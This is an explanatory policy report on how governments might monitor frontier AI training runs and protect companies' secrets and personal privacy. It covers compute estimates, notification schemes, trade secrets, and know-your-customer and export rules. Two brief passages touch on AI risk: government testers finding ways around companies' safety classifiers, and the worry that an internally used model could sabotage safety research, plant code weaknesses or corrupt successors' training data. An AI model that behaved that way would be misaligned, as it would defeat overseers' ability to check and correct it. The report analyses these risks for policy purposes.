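# Privacy and Commercial Confidentiality in Government Monitoring of Frontier AI Training Runs

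## What does it mean for a government to monitor a training run?

Government monitoring of AI training means that a state collects information about how companies build their largest AI models, often before the public knows the models exist. This information may range from a short notice that a company plans a large computation to the answers an unreleased model gives official testers. Companies closely guard much of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) notes that leading developers increasingly withhold even how much computation they used to train their flagship models.

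A *training run* is the computation by which a model learns from data. The model is a very large set of numbers, called *parameters* or *weights*, in a fixed arrangement. During the run, chips pass text through the model as *tokens* (words or fragments of words), measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the parameters slightly. After many repetitions, the company has a file of weights, and anyone who copies that file has, for most purposes, the model. Training a *frontier model*, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, takes weeks or months. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 90 to 100 days, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* (Lee, 2025).

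### Counting the operations

*Compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP). It measures an amount of work, whereas a chip's speed is a rate. For many language models a simple approximation gives the total:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from the work that each parameter causes for each token. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) breaks it down into about two operations on the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, and about four on the backward pass, when the computer works out how to change each parameter. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 16.7 trillion tokens therefore needs

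6 × (1 × 10^12) × (16.7 × 10^12) ≈ 10^26 operations.

That figure can trigger legal duties when it passes a set level, called a *compute threshold*. A US order of 2023, since revoked, required reports on models above 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act imposes duties at 10^25. The approximation suits models that use every parameter for every token. For models that activate only some of their parameters at a time, the calculation should include only the active ones.

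A monitor can also calculate the total without knowing anything about the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieve. In one worked example, a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. If each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of that, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. On the same assumptions, the trillion-parameter run above would need about 56 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips for about 94 days.

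The first method uses the size of the model and of its dataset, which only the developer knows. The second uses the number of chips and how long they run, which the owner of the data centre also knows. The European Commission accepts either, provided the company judges its estimate accurate to within 30%, a margin that allows for estimates made before the run is over. Companies make such estimates in advance because they need to plan for the expense. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the computing cost of a 10^26 run at about $70 million.

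### Four forms of monitoring

A government can learn about a run in four main ways, and they reach different stages of it.

| Form | Before the run | During the run | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training notification | Expected size and dates | Notice that a run is under way or has crossed a threshold | Notice that the run has ended |
| Detailed report | Security measures, planned tests | Updates and answers to officials' questions | Test results and safeguards |
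| Model access | Nothing to test yet | Tests on saved, half-trained versions | Tests on the finished model, before or after release |
| Compute monitoring | Chip purchases, new data centres, cloud bookings | Scale and pattern of the computation | Billing and usage records |

A *training notification* reveals the least information. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what a company could disclose before a run. The first two items, the expected dates and the expected compute, would be enough for a notification. The rest belong in a *detailed report*: a description of the dataset, the capabilities the company expects, the location and power source of the computing cluster, the security measures, and the names of the testers and how many weeks they will have. The paper builds on a 2024 pledge by sixteen companies to share details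 too sensitive for the public with trusted parties, including home governments, and it does not propose publishing everything on the list.

*Model access* lets officials or their experts test the model themselves instead of relying on the company's description. Deeper access exposes more. Someone who can only put questions to a model sees only its behaviour. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes deeper access, in which Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous use. The testers found several ways around the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them, but for a while the testers knew how to bypass both companies' filters.

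*Compute monitoring* need not involve the developer. Most AI development runs on chips rented from a *cloud provider*, which bills by the chip-hour and so already knows roughly how much each customer computes. Sastry and colleagues add that training looks different from everyday use even from outside, because a cluster that serves users needs constant internet traffic, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored nearby. A *know-your-customer rule* requires providers to verify and record who their customers are, which links the computation to a named customer. Compute monitoring is hard to place on a single scale of exposure, because a count of chip-hours reveals far less about a model than a detailed report does, but a provider's records cover all its customers, including those who have never trained a frontier model.

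### Why governments want to hear early

The most obvious reason to monitor a training run is to give the government time to prepare. Before the recent reporting schemes, Belfield recounts, a state would first hear of a powerful new model from the company's own blog post. If testers know when training will end, they can reserve staff and prepare their tests, and other agencies can ready cyber defences, police work or schools. These preparations require an end date and a forecast of capability, but hardly a description of the dataset. Belfield argues for requesting more information so that governments can check the items against one another. Duration, compute, dataset size and expected capability should be consistent, and a mismatch is a reason to ask questions.

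A second concern is that a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reports growing evidence that companies use models internally, sometimes long before release, and suggests that they may eventually keep their best models in-house permanently. Anthropic described its Mythos model as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Charnock and colleagues, who cite this statement, worry that a faulty or compromised model doing AI research could skew safety studies, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data of its successors. A law that applies only from release would not cover internal use before then. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with medicine, where companies send trial protocols to the US drug regulator before testing begins.

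Notifying officials of a run does little to address that worry, because they learn that a model is coming but not what the company will do with it. Some proposals therefore cover use directly. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the group Americans for Responsible Innovation called for companies to reveal what part AI plays in building their new models.

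Theft is another concern, because the weights have value well before the run ends, and a thief who takes them gets the result without paying for the training. Heim and Koessler note that a company which estimates its compute beforehand can put strong security in place before the run starts. Belfield adds that a forewarned cyber agency could help protect the dataset and the cluster from spies and saboteurs. The need to prepare security is probably the best argument for notice before a run begins, since testers can manage with notice partway through.

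### Is compute the right trigger?

Any scheme of early notice needs a rule about which runs count, and most rules so far have been based on compute. Heim and Koessler give the standard defence, which is that compute is easy to calculate, a developer can estimate it before training, and cutting it generally reduces capability. Compute also helps protect confidentiality, since a cloud provider can check the amount used without seeing the model's design or data, whereas a trigger based on capability requires somebody to examine the model.

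The same paper calls compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's *loss*, a measure of its prediction error. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but all three relationships are loose. The paper concludes that a threshold should serve only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer study. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also recommends using compute thresholds as a first filter, if governments use them at all.

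Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think training compute is already failing as a proxy. Their main example is o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024 that was trained to reason at length before answering. Its results improve with the computing power it uses to answer a question, which isn't counted as training compute. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. *Distillation*, in which a large model's outputs are used to train a smaller one, creates a similar problem because the European Commission's guidelines don't require the smaller model's total to include the compute used to train the larger one.

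How to count a run's compute is also open to argument. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only *pre-training*, the long first stage of a run, because later refinement usually added about 1%. A year later Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates of 10 to 20% for the later stages, and expected the figure to rise. They ask whether a total should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or the compute spent on failed experiments. The European Commission counts the compute for artificial data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the company throws away, but excludes failed experiments whose results the company discards. Another jurisdiction could decide differently. The choice would not matter for a run at five times the threshold, but a company just under the threshold has reason to prefer a method that keeps it there.

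A fixed compute threshold also catches more companies each year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10^26, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) separately gives a similar median forecast of 24 by the end of 2026. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks objected on these grounds to a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25, saying it would eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Unless governments raise their thresholds, they will hold sensitive files on many more companies, including many far from the frontier.

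Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate large developers as companies, with a trigger such as annual spending on AI research. The regulator would then not have to argue over what counts toward a run's compute total, though it would still need to see the company's accounts. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not object to gathering information, and they consider helping the government and the public understand the risks a chief purpose of regulation. They disagree with defenders of compute thresholds about who should have to report, but the case for early notice holds whichever side is right. Compute will probably stay in use as a first screen, because no other measure is as easy to obtain before a model exists.

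### What is secret, and from whom

Three kinds of interest are at stake when a company reports. A *trade secret* is information that has commercial value because others do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. US federal law and the EU's trade secrets directive use much the same test. The recipe for mixing a training dataset could qualify. Once a trade secret becomes generally known, it permanently loses legal protection. *Commercial confidentiality* is the broader interest in keeping business and technical information from competitors and the public, such as a planned release date, which is sensitive only until the launch. *Personal privacy* is the interest of identifiable people, such as an engineer named in a security plan or an individual who rents cloud computing, and does not cover company secrets in the same file.

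Who reads the report also matters. Government officials are the first readers, and a company that wants secrecy from them is asking that they never receive the information. Competitors would like to know dates, costs and methods, and may learn them from a leak or from an official who changes jobs. Foreign states want much the same information and have intelligence services to get it. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator's collected reports would be "a uniquely attractive target for commercial and sovereign espionage". The public also has a claim to the information, since schools, researchers and workers have to prepare for new models too, but competitors and foreign states can read anything that is made public.

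The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release their records to anyone who asks, unless one of nine exemptions applies. *Exemption 4* covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, while others protect classified material, personal privacy and information that another statute keeps secret. When an exemption covers only part of a document, the agency normally removes (*redacts*) the protected passages and releases the rest.

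## What could a notification reveal about a company's plans?

A training notification may contain only a start date and an amount of compute. But competitors already know roughly how large the company's data centres are and how long its earlier models took to reach the market. If they saw the notification, they could sometimes combine its confidential figures with this public information to work out something the company never reported.

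### Estimating the release date

Suppose a company notifies its government that a run of 10^26 operations will start on 1 March, and a competitor obtains the notice. The competitor believes that the company will use a cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Clusters run well below their peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, so the competitor assumes that this one achieves 40%. The run would then take

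10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

and end around 30 March. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. At 30% utilisation the run takes 39 days, and if the company keeps half the cluster for other work, it takes 58 days at the original 40%. Even so, the competitor now has reason to expect a new model in the spring or early summer, and can plan its own launch around that.

The gap between the end of training and release is harder to predict. In June 2026, Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported that Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) had finished training a model with 1.5 trillion parameters and aimed to release it in mid-June. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* identifies this model as the basis of Grok 4.5, which came out on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The company missed its target by about three weeks even though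 the main training was already done. The start date of training is an even worse guide to release. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*, Musk told investors that Grok 5 was in training and would launch in early 2026, but the model the company released in August 2026 was Grok 4.6.

Musk volunteered these milestones, and others leak. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* that Sam Altman had told staff in a memo that OpenAI had finished initial development of its next major model. The memo also promised a "very strong model" in "a few weeks", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. In these cases, a government notice would add little to what competitors already knew. It would matter more for a company that had kept quiet, because competitors could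 change their own plans to beat its dates, as Belfield notes, though that risk ends when the model comes out.

If the notice also gives an end date, the competitor can work backwards from the run's duration to estimate utilisation. A 29-day run implies 40%, and a 23-day run implies 50%. A company that reaches 50% gets a quarter more training out of the same chips than at 40%, and its competitors would like to know that this is possible. The estimate is rough, since a sensible schedule includes time for breakdowns, but utilisation reflects engineering skill, and the information stays valuable after the launch.

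### Estimating the size of the model

The formula for compute (6 × parameters × training tokens) has two unknowns, so a competitor who knows only the total needs a second relationship between them. A common choice is the rule of thumb from 2022 that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. It comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. If N is the number of parameters, the number of tokens is 20N, and

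10^26 = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

N = √(10^26 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.9 × 10^12

The competitor would infer a model of about 0.9 trillion parameters, trained on about 18 trillion tokens.

Models with published details show how far off this rule can be. Epoch AI lists Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, from which the rule predicts about 560 billion parameters. The true figure is 405 billion, so the error is tolerable. For DeepSeek-V3, at 3.4 × 10^24 operations, the rule predicts 170 billion parameters and 3.4 trillion tokens. Both predictions are off by a factor of about four. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses only 37 billion for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

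Training on twenty tokens per parameter gets the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, but developers depart from this ratio because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run once it has millions of users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters in models with downloadable weights has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. DeepSeek-V3 used 400 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a run of 10^26 operations would produce a model with 0.2 trillion active parameters, trained on 82 trillion tokens. If the model also had DeepSeek-V3's proportion of inactive parameters, it would have about 3.7 trillion parameters in total. The competitor therefore cannot tell whether the model will have more or fewer parameters than the first guess of 0.9 trillion.

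Even without the model's size, the compute total indicates what the company is spending and, loosely, how capable it expects the model to be. Companies have become less willing to publish it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose and found that the average had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute and training data were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies in the index, published its compute in 2024 and stopped in 2025.

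Outsiders try to estimate the training compute that companies don't disclose. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* marks an estimate as "Speculative" when, for example, it relies on partial information about hardware, benchmark scores or leaks. To find models trained with more than 10^25 operations, Epoch AI searched recent releases, benchmark rankings and popular downloads, which works only after a model is released. A leaked notification would give competitors a more accurate figure months earlier.

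### What the data centre already shows

A cluster large enough for frontier training is difficult to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes an open database that tracks the largest sites through satellite images and building permits, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its staff use that evidence to estimate power, computing capacity and construction cost. Competitors can also buy this kind of tracking. The consultancy SemiAnalysis sells its own satellite-based tracking to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Some owners announce the figures themselves. In September 2026 Musk posted details of SpaceXAI's two main clusters, as reported in Sina's *马斯克秀SpaceXAI公司AI算力，目标6个月跻身行业领先* (2026).

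The outside estimates disagree, though. According to *Data Centers 2026*, from the newsletter datacenterrichness, Epoch AI expects Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic is the customer, to be the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth. A figure reported to a government would settle such differences. It could also connect a particular run to a particular site. Satellite images cannot do this with any confidence because, according to Epoch AI, companies use these sites "to experiment on, train, and deploy AI models". Belfield expects this uncertainty to shrink, arguing that a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for frontier training. Until it does, knowing where a run takes place is more useful to a saboteur or spy than to a competitor, who gains little from knowing which building holds the chips.

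Competitors care more about what the chips cost, because the cost per unit shows who has found a cheaper way to build. A notification scheme can work without that information. When SpaceX prepared to sell shares in 2026, an early draft of its filing gave the construction cost of two clusters as $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that the company removed this figure but disclosed its contract to supply Anthropic with computing power for $1.25 billion a month. Total spending is often visible already. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

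### What only a detailed report would reveal

A bare notification gives a competitor an approximate release window, a rough computing bill and perhaps a hint of efficiency, but no reliable information about the model's size or design. A competitor or thief would need the detailed report to learn about the data, methods, security arrangements and test results.

The sensitivity of *training data* depends on how much detail the company gives. A government worried about biological weapons may need to know only whether the dataset contains genetic sequences, and a yes or no gives competitors little. From a list of sources, competitors could learn which publishers to approach and which data they had missed. The list could also expose scraped copyrighted material and help people who want to sue, an allegation that Belfield records. A company may therefore have reasons for secrecy unrelated to competition.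 The data itself is also worth stealing. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, describes a breach that month in which hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

*Training methods* include the design of the model, the sequence of training steps and practical knowledge of what works. Toner notes that such a secret often fits into a few sentences, perhaps only one, and that researchers remember many of them when they change employers. Companies publish some of this information but leave out the useful part. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) credits the model's improvement partly to "an improved optimizer and training recipe" (an optimizer is the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and explains that an earlier model generated some of the training examples. A competitor learns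 from this which parts of the process to work on. A competitor that obtained a report describing the new optimizer would not have to do that work, and no later remedy could undo the disclosure.

Details of *weight security* are useful mainly to thieves. Toner estimates that the weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes, which makes copying them out of a company difficult but possible. A plan that showed where the file is stored and which transfers trigger an alarm would make it easier. Belfield suggests telling the public only whether security is good enough to meet the company's commitments, and telling the government the actual measures and the company's level on a five-level scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Some companies have already published their level. A leaked security plan, unlike a leaked training method, loses its value once the company changes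 its security measures, provided the company discovers the leak in time.

*Test results* are the part of a report that companies publish most readily. Wan and colleagues found that most flagship models come with extensive evaluations, but companies say little about their methods, and none adequately discloses how much the test questions overlap with the training data. Before release, the results would show a competitor what performance it will soon have to match. Results on dangerous abilities need protection for longer, because an account of how testers got a model to help with a cyberattack is also useful to attackers. The testers' names are less sensitive, since companies usually publish them later.

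### Who should receive what

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024), which has several contributors from Google DeepMind, proposes sharing different information with different recipients. Only governments would receive information about how companies develop and deploy models, including the architecture, compute, data and training techniques of upcoming runs, and even the reward functions, which define what a model learns to aim for. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would also go to other developers and to independent experts. To prevent free-riding, developers would have to contribute reports in order to receive them. An incident report shared with other developers would describe the dangerous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, compute and data.

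Belfield's paper on sharing information "before and during training" starts from individual items of information and, for most of them, weighs the public benefit of publication against the commercial harm. The table compares the two schemes and orders the items by how much damage a leak could do and how long the damage would last.

| Item, most sensitive first | Recipients in Kolt and colleagues' scheme | Belfield's approach |
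|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Government only | Not on the list |
| Weight security | Government, other developers, experts | Public assurance, with details for government |
| Training data | Government only | Weigh publication against commercial harm |
| Test results before release | Government, other developers, experts | Covers expected capability, to be weighed in the same way |
| Total compute | Government only | Weigh publication against commercial harm |
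| Start and end dates | Government only, as part of upcoming runs | Weigh publication against commercial harm |
| Cluster size and location | Government only | Weigh publication, with full details for government if they raise risk |

The schemes differ most over security. Kolt and colleagues would let other developers and experts see a company's encryption standards, access controls and staff screening, so that weaker companies could learn from stronger ones. Belfield would share full details only with trusted parties such as the home government. His caution about specifics seems right, since each additional reader could leak them, and a company can learn good practice from a general standard without seeing a competitor's security details. Sharing between competitors can also raise antitrust concerns, which Belfield would address by limiting the content or by passing it through a government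 or another third party.

Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that their categories can overlap. A technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably is both a safeguard, which other developers should see, and a product improvement, which they should not see. They give examples from cybersecurity and biosecurity but no general rule for separating safeguards from product improvements. Governments also vary in their ability to protect and understand what they receive, so Kolt and colleagues suggest sending cyber findings to a cyber agency and biological findings to a biosecurity agency, rather than sending everything to one office.

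The 2024 pledge that Belfield builds on already contains part of this division. At an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before releasing a model and, "as appropriate, before and during training", and to be open with the public about how they do so. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), makes an exception where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Companies should still give the withheld details to trusted parties, including their home governments. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* also describes the exception as a limit on what the public learns.

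A company is therefore misreading the Seoul pledge if it cites the pledge as grounds for withholding commercial information from its own government. The pledge is weak in other respects, because it is voluntary and neither lists the items to report nor sets a deadline for reporting on individual runs. It calls for sharing details with governments only "as appropriate," and companies judge for themselves what is disproportionate. A company's *home government* is the government of the country where it has its headquarters, so an American developer can satisfy the pledge without telling European officials anything it withholds from the public.

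### Should trade secrets limit what governments learn?

Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and once sat on OpenAI's board, argues that concerns about intellectual property "must not be used as an excuse" for withholding information that would help governments and the public reduce risks. She thinks they need test results, the goals that companies train their models to pursue, companies' reasons for believing that their safeguards are adequate, and data on how far AI is automating their research. She sees little overlap between this information and the secrets that give a company its lead, such as architectures, training recipes and full datasets. She also wants employees to be free to report dangers.

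She accepts that forcing companies to reveal information that damages their competitiveness would be a mistake. She proposes choosing the recipient carefully. Some information can go to the public, results that bear on national security can go directly to the government, and an outside auditor can examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a non-disclosure agreement. She adds that commercial secrets are already at risk inside the companies. An intruder took technical information from OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and in January 2026 a US court convicted a former Google employee, Linwei Ding, of stealing secrets that largely concerned Google's AI chips. In 2025 testimony published by CSET, she had told a House subcommittee that the government could protect companies' secrets and monitor their technology at the same time.

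Toner's last point is the easiest to use against her, because a report to the government creates a second copy of a secret while the company keeps the first. If the company's copy has a 10% chance of leaking and the government's has a 5% chance, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one leaks is 14.5%. Excellent government security can make the increase small, but it cannot bring the risk below the original 10%. Keeping the report short does not solve the problem either if, as Toner observes, a valuable secret can be a single sentence.

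Opponents can also deny that safety information and trade secrets are as separate as she suggests. To explain why it trusts its safeguards, a company may have to describe how it trained the model, and figures on automated research show how quickly it expects to improve. Kolt and colleagues raise the same problem about safety techniques. They also warn that a duty to hand over test results may discourage some developers from testing rigorously, because a bad result could damage their reputation or appear in a lawsuit. The government would then learn less than it expected, and the models would be less safe. The same paper proposes legal protection for companies that report in good faith, which would ease the fear of lawsuits, but companies would still worry about their reputations.

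These objections are persuasive for training methods and detailed security plans. They are much less persuasive for a date, a compute total or a summary of test results, where a leak does limited or temporary harm and officials have a clear use for the information. Toner's list includes no dates or compute totals, so her argument is mainly about detailed reports, but it applies more strongly to notifications because they contain less worth stealing. For the most sensitive items, the best compromise is probably to have an auditor read documents at the company's offices, so that no copy leaves the building. This would protect datasets and code better than ideas, which an auditor can remember.

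## Whose personal privacy is at stake?

The simplest training notification barely affects anyone's privacy, since it contains only a date, a compute total and the name of the employee who signs it. A government could also receive personal data through staff names in a detailed report, training data and user conversations that officials see during an inspection, the identities of cloud customers, and records of what those customers compute. When an auditor reads a dataset at the developer's offices, the developer's secrets stay in the building, but the auditor still sees whatever the dataset contains about other people.

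Sharing staff names affects the fewest people. Belfield's list of items to share includes the names of a model's testers, and a security plan may name the engineers who can access the weights. A foreign intelligence service that obtained the plan would know whom to bribe or threaten. The company can remove most of this danger by giving job titles and one contact person instead of a full list of names, because officials need to know how many people have access but seldom who they are.

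### What an inspector could read

Developers take much of their training text from the public web, which includes people's names, addresses and old forum posts. Some also train on conversations with users. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses. An official who tests a model can therefore come across personal data without opening the dataset.

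A report that only describes the dataset doesn't expose personal information. The risk comes when officials want to check the description or investigate how somebody misused a model. To find out whether a dataset includes genetic sequences, they could ask the company to run a search and show them the count. Protecting privacy is harder when they investigate misuse, because the evidence is the conversations themselves, in which people also discuss their illnesses and marriages. In November 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, to news organisations suing it over copyright. That was a private lawsuit, but a government investigator might want a similar sample. Removing names protects people less when they have told the chatbot their job, town and diagnosis.

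The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) counts consulting or retrieving personal data as "processing", so a national authority that only reads the data still needs a legal basis and a specific purpose. It may look only at what that purpose requires, must keep the data secure, and must delete it when it is no longer needed. Processing data about health, religion, politics or sexuality requires further justification. A 2018 regulation puts similar duties on the EU's own institutions, including the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest models.

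The closest precedent is a 2022 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. Latvia's tax authority had asked a classified-advertising website for the phone numbers of people selling vehicles, and wanted the site to keep supplying them. The court held that the GDPR applied to the request. The authority could collect such data in quantity, but only what it needed for a specific purpose, and for no longer than strictly necessary. By the same reasoning, an authority that wants to know about virus sequences would struggle to justify copying billions of web pages if a search on the company's own machines would answer the question. Technical methods that limit what an inspector sees would make the necessity requirement easier still to meet.

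Copying the model instead of the data may not avoid these duties. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Regulators must judge each case by how likely it is that someone could extract the data. But the GDPR doesn't cover member states' national security work, so an intelligence agency that inspected a model for that purpose would answer to national law.

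### Checking who rents the chips

Inspections would expose data that developers already hold, while know-your-customer rules make companies collect more data. The idea comes from banks, which must establish who a client is before opening an account. Applying it to cloud computing would stop a foreign state or a criminal from renting a large cluster under a false name.

The fullest American attempt is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposal from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls. It combined two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from using rented American servers to conceal themselves. President Biden's order of October 2023 added reports on foreign customers who train large AI models.

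Under the proposal, providers would have collected each customer's name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to access the account. They would have collected this from Americans too, to tell who was foreign, but would have had to verify only foreign customers' identities. If the customer was a company, the checks would have extended to its *beneficial owners*, meaning any individual who owned at least 25% of it or exercised substantial control over it. Commerce left out national identity numbers because it considered collecting them unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

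These checks had no compute threshold and applied to free trials. The proposal defined cloud services broadly enough to include proxy services, which people use to hide their location online. Someone who had never trained a model and only wanted to browse or publish anonymously might have had to identify themselves. This was the most intrusive part of the proposal for personal privacy, and it came from the 2021 order on hacking, which predates government interest in frontier training runs.

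Most of the information would have stayed with the provider, which would have had to keep its verification records for two years after the account was closed or last used and limit access to staff who needed them. But if a provider knew, or had good reason to believe, that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks, it would have had to report the run to Commerce, along with all the identifying details listed above. The proposal did not say how many operations made a model "large" and left the technical conditions to later rules.

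US investigators can already get much of this information, one customer at a time. The Stored Communications Act lets them subpoena a subscriber's name, address, payment details and network addresses, but they generally need a warrant to read stored content. The proposal would have ensured that the subscriber records existed and were accurate, and in training cases would have sent them to the government without a subpoena. The people named in those reports would have had little protection afterwards. The Privacy Act of 1974, the main statute on personal records in federal files, covers only US citizens and permanent residents, and by definition most of these customers were not in either group.

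Privacy was a minor theme in the objections that Commerce recorded. It had received 21 comments on an earlier notice in 2021, and the most common concern was cost. Some commenters expected criminals to evade the checks, and some warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. Others asked Commerce to respect the GDPR and California's privacy law, but many wanted police to have easier access to internet domain registration records, which the GDPR had made harder to obtain. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology think tank, supported the goal but found "multiple deficiencies" that would make the proposed measures ineffective.

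Commerce answered the GDPR point in one sentence, saying the information was either unprotected or exempt. That seems too quick. The proposal also required foreign resellers of American cloud services to identify their customers and pass on reports of training runs, so a reseller in Germany might have had to send a customer's details to Washington. Under the GDPR, a foreign authority's demand is generally enforceable only if an international agreement supports it, although companies can sometimes transfer the data on other grounds.

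The evasion objection also applies to privacy, because a hacker with a stolen identity can pass the check while honest customers hand over details that somebody may later steal. Commerce anticipated such identity theft and wanted providers to have a procedure for people whose information a fraudster had used to open an account.

Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation ended the mandate for reports on foreign training runs but left the 2021 order in place, so general identity checks kept their legal basis.

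### Customer checks in the 2026 export rules

Since then, customer checks have returned through export controls. A rule that took effect in January 2026 allows case-by-case approval of some chip sales to China and Macau. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists know-your-customer and remote-access safeguards among the conditions exporters must meet.

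A much broader rule followed on 19 November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could often rent them in another country. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the Bureau of Industry and Security held in 2009 and again in 2014 that export rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that exemption. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

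"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of *total processing performance* (TPP), as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an Nvidia H100 working on 16-bit numbers,

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

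At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The licensing rule therefore applies to customers far smaller than a frontier developer, though still much bigger than an individual renting a few chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres to check their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them, even through other companies, so that the data centres know whether they need a licence. Much of this information is in company registers, but tracing indirect ownership can lead to named shareholders. Data centres must keep checking after the chips arrive, because they also need a licence if they later begin to serve such a customer above the limit. Those already doing so when the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. The rule also amends the record-keeping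 part of the export regulations, which generally requires companies to keep their records for five years and produce them when officials ask.

Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest, since the limit applies to the total across linked data centres. This gives providers a reason to sort customers by the nationality of their owners. For most large customers, the concern is commercial confidentiality. Personal privacy is at stake only when a business is so small or closely held that its ownership record describes a particular person. The 2024 proposal would have affected far more individuals, but it gave them a chance to object first. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the 2026 rule took effect without prior notice and comment. The public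 can comment until 19 January 2027.

### Is compute monitoring surveillance?

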